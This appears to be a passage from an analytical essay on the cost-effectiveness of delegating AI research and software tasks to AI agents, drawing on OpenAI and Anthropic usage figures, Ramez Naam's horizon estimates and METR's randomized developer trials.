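| Implied 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

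At these prices, agents were much more expensive than the $150-an-hour researcher in March and slightly cheaper by October. The last three rows are rough because they come from a logistic curve through only two points, using the logarithmic midpoint of each range. Both slopes fall within the 0.4 to 0.7 range suggested earlier for METR's tasks. In this comparison, the slope from benchmarks matches the slope for research fairly well, but the horizon does not.

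#### Naam's 15-minute horizon

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated from the September report that OpenAI's agents had an 80% horizon of about 15 minutes. Even on tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes, they succeeded without intervention only 86% of the time. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he uses the November data and estimates a horizon of 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools. He estimates 9 minutes for Google's agents. Horizons extrapolated from a general index of AI capability are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

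Naam is right that benchmark horizons don't transfer directly to research, but the factor of 33 probably overstates the difference. The longer horizon in that comparison is an extrapolation. The longest 80% horizon METR had measured by May was 3 hours 6 minutes, about 12 times OpenAI's 16 minutes. OpenAI's October models are newer than the one METR measured, so comparing the same models would show a larger gap. Familiarity with the work could explain much of the gap. METR's contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers on the same problems, so if the classifier's times are for OpenAI's own staff, the same task would be assigned a much shorter time at OpenAI than in METR's suite.

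Most cost decisions also don't require 80% success. The break-even rate in the example is 33%, and OpenAI's agents exceeded it on tasks far longer than 16 minutes. Between March and October, the implied curve's 50% horizon grew 2.6-fold while its 80% horizon grew by only about 30%, so people can disagree about the rate of progress depending on which horizon they use.

#### The cost of interventions

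Many attempts counted as failures in the table may have succeeded after some help. In the September report, over half of the successful 4–8 hour tasks from the previous six months had needed at least one intervention. Counting these tasks as failures that a person must redo overstates the agent's cost, but counting them as ordinary successes understates it because the help took time.

Suppose that an agent completes 35% of 6-hour tasks alone and another 35% with help, and that a researcher does the remaining 30%. If the help takes a tenth of the time the researcher would need to do the task, a completed task costs about $600 in the example, compared with $900 for the researcher alone. If the help takes half that time, the cost is about $730. A user who discards every attempt that needs help pays $885, which saves only $15. The cost therefore depends heavily on how long the help takes, but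 OpenAI has reported only whether help was given.

#### Which tasks the success rates describe

OpenAI's researchers choose which tasks to delegate to agents. According to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), the company cautions that changes in these choices may explain part of the improvement since March. If researchers mostly delegate work that suits agents, *p* is too high for research as a whole.

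Success also depends on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring a training run, but at only 25% of those that involved writing code for inference systems, which run trained models. TechRadar reports rates of 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure. At the example's prices, it would be well worth delegating monitoring but not inference code. Task length may explain some of this variation, since checking on a training run is often quicker than writing a system to serve a model.

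#### What the agents cost

The spending data suggest that the example's attempt cost is too low. In October, the median OpenAI researcher used about $2,400 of agent computing a day at the company's list prices. At the example's $20 per hour of task length, this would pay for attempts at 120 hours of work. The researcher would need 24 hours a day to check them at the example's rate of 12 minutes per hour of task length. Either attempts cost OpenAI much more than $20 per hour of task length, or its researchers check much less than in the example.

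If the median researcher spent four hours a day on checking at the example's rate, they could check attempts at 20 hours' worth of tasks. Each hour of task length would then cost $120 in computing and $30 in checking. That equals the researcher's $150, so the agent would save nothing even if it always succeeded. The true cost is probably lower, since OpenAI doesn't pay list prices for its own models and some of the runs may explore ideas that nobody would have paid a person to try. But the $2,400 covers only the agents' computing, and the cost of running experiments would be extra.

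*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) describes a survey that asked 101 OpenAI researchers what they would give up for three months to keep their access to the agents. The median answer was 40% of their team or 30% of its computing power. If six people with agents produce as much as ten without them, each produces 1.67 times as much. This is between the 1.5 that the example gives with one attempt per task and the 2.15 it gives with independent retries. The survey is weak support for the example because the question was hypothetical.

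### Anthropic's share of work led by Claude

Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from 1% in March, according to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026). In the work Claude led, people supervised only the general direction. Anthropic used its own models to make these ratings. Naam observes that in the company's graph, AI leads or collaborates on more than 90% of tasks but completes none entirely by itself.

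The index measures a share of work, not a success rate, and doesn't show how many attempts or how much checking the work took. It is more useful for estimating how much of a task mix agents can handle. In the previous section's mix, agents did 80% of the research hours. If they did only 26%, and each completed hour took 24 minutes to check, output per human hour would rise by a factor of 1.2 instead of 2.15. The real gain is probably higher, because this calculation leaves out any time saved on tasks where people and AI collaborate.

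METR made a broader estimate after reviewing Anthropic's internal data, guessing that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of the recent acceleration in the company's progress. Noahpinion points out in *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* that the estimate is hard to assess because the data are not public. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. In either case, a company's overall rate of progress isn't enough to determine *p*, *c* or *v* separately.

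### How long developers took with and without AI

A randomized trial can measure how success, checking and repairs together affect working time. METR ran one in early 2025 with 16 experienced open-source developers and 246 software issues, randomly deciding for each issue whether the developers could use AI. METR estimated that they took 19% longer on issues where AI was allowed.

Lijo reproduced this result from METR's public data and showed that it depends on the type of average. The 19% figure compares geometric means, which describe the typical issue. Total hours rose by 24%, with a 95% interval from 0.4% to 53%. An employer pays for total hours, so the 24% estimate is the relevant one for costs. The issues done with AI happened to be longer, and without adjusting for this, the increase in total hours was 34%.

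The trial doesn't show which cost was responsible. Let *r* be the share of the human time that goes to instructing the agent, waiting for it and checking its work. Suppose that the developers had delegated every issue once and repaired the failures. Their time, relative to working without AI, would be

r + (1 − p)ρ = 1.24

If no attempt was usable and the developers redid everything from scratch, *r* would be 24%, close to the example's 20%. If they repaired every attempt, and each repair took 54% of the human time, as METR estimates, *r* would be 70%. Both cases fit the same slowdown, but in the first developers need a better agent, while in the second they mainly need quicker ways to check its work.

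The trial also doesn't show exactly how often AI helped, because developers did each issue only once, either with or without AI. Lijo could only establish that AI saved time on between 3% and 82% of the issues. If the true share is near the upper end, developers could have gained by choosing better which issues to use AI on.

The trial also provides a little evidence on the failure loss *L*. When AI was allowed, developers spent 14.9 minutes per issue fixing problems that reviewers had found, compared with 9.7 minutes when it wasn't. The extra 5 minutes would cost $13 at the example's wage. The difference was not statistically significant, and it covers only errors that a reviewer caught. Errors that got past the reviewer could have cost much more.

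The trial tested tools that are now well over a year old, and in METR's follow-up in late 2025, AI appeared to speed developers up instead. The nine developers who returned from the first trial took 18% less time with AI on the typical issue and 25% less in total, though METR warned that selection may have affected the results. The follow-up suggests that costs have fallen since the first trial, but it is too small to show by how much.

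Developers in the first trial misjudged their own speedup by about 40 percentage points. This is a reason to distrust survey answers such as those of OpenAI's researchers, even though the researchers have far better agents than the developers had.

### What no public study of research measures

None of this work measures how often a wrong research result passes a check (*f*) or what it costs when one does (*D*). OpenAI acknowledges that apparently finished work can need substantial correction, but that doesn't give a value for *f*. *D* is even harder to estimate because the damage may appear months later in someone else's project.

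These gaps matter because the savings on real research tasks are small. With OpenAI's October success rates and the example's prices, delegating a 3-hour task stops saving money once the average failed attempt does $106 of damage, which is the cost of 42 minutes of a researcher's time. For a 6-hour task, the limit is $23, or 9 minutes. One false finding that misleads a colleague for a day would cancel the savings from many tasks.

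The calculation also lacks a figure for the cost of checking research work. METR asked the maintainers who reviewed AI patches to record how long each review took and how long they would need to write the patch themselves. Comparing the two times would give the checking share for software, but METR's write-up reports only what the maintainers accepted, not the times. GDPval's checking share of 27% comes from office work, where a reviewer can usually judge a document without repeating an experiment.

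Two further unknowns are how often an agent succeeds when it retries a research task it has failed and how often researchers themselves fail at the tasks they delegate.

A laboratory could collect most of this from its own work. For every delegated task, it would need to record the cost of each attempt, the time spent checking and helping, and the result of any retry. To estimate *f*, an auditor could check a random sample of accepted results without knowing whether a person or an agent produced them. Measuring the overall effect on working time would take much more data. Lijo calculates that detecting a 10% change would require about 1,350 issues, more than five times as many as in METR's trial, with proportionally more developers.
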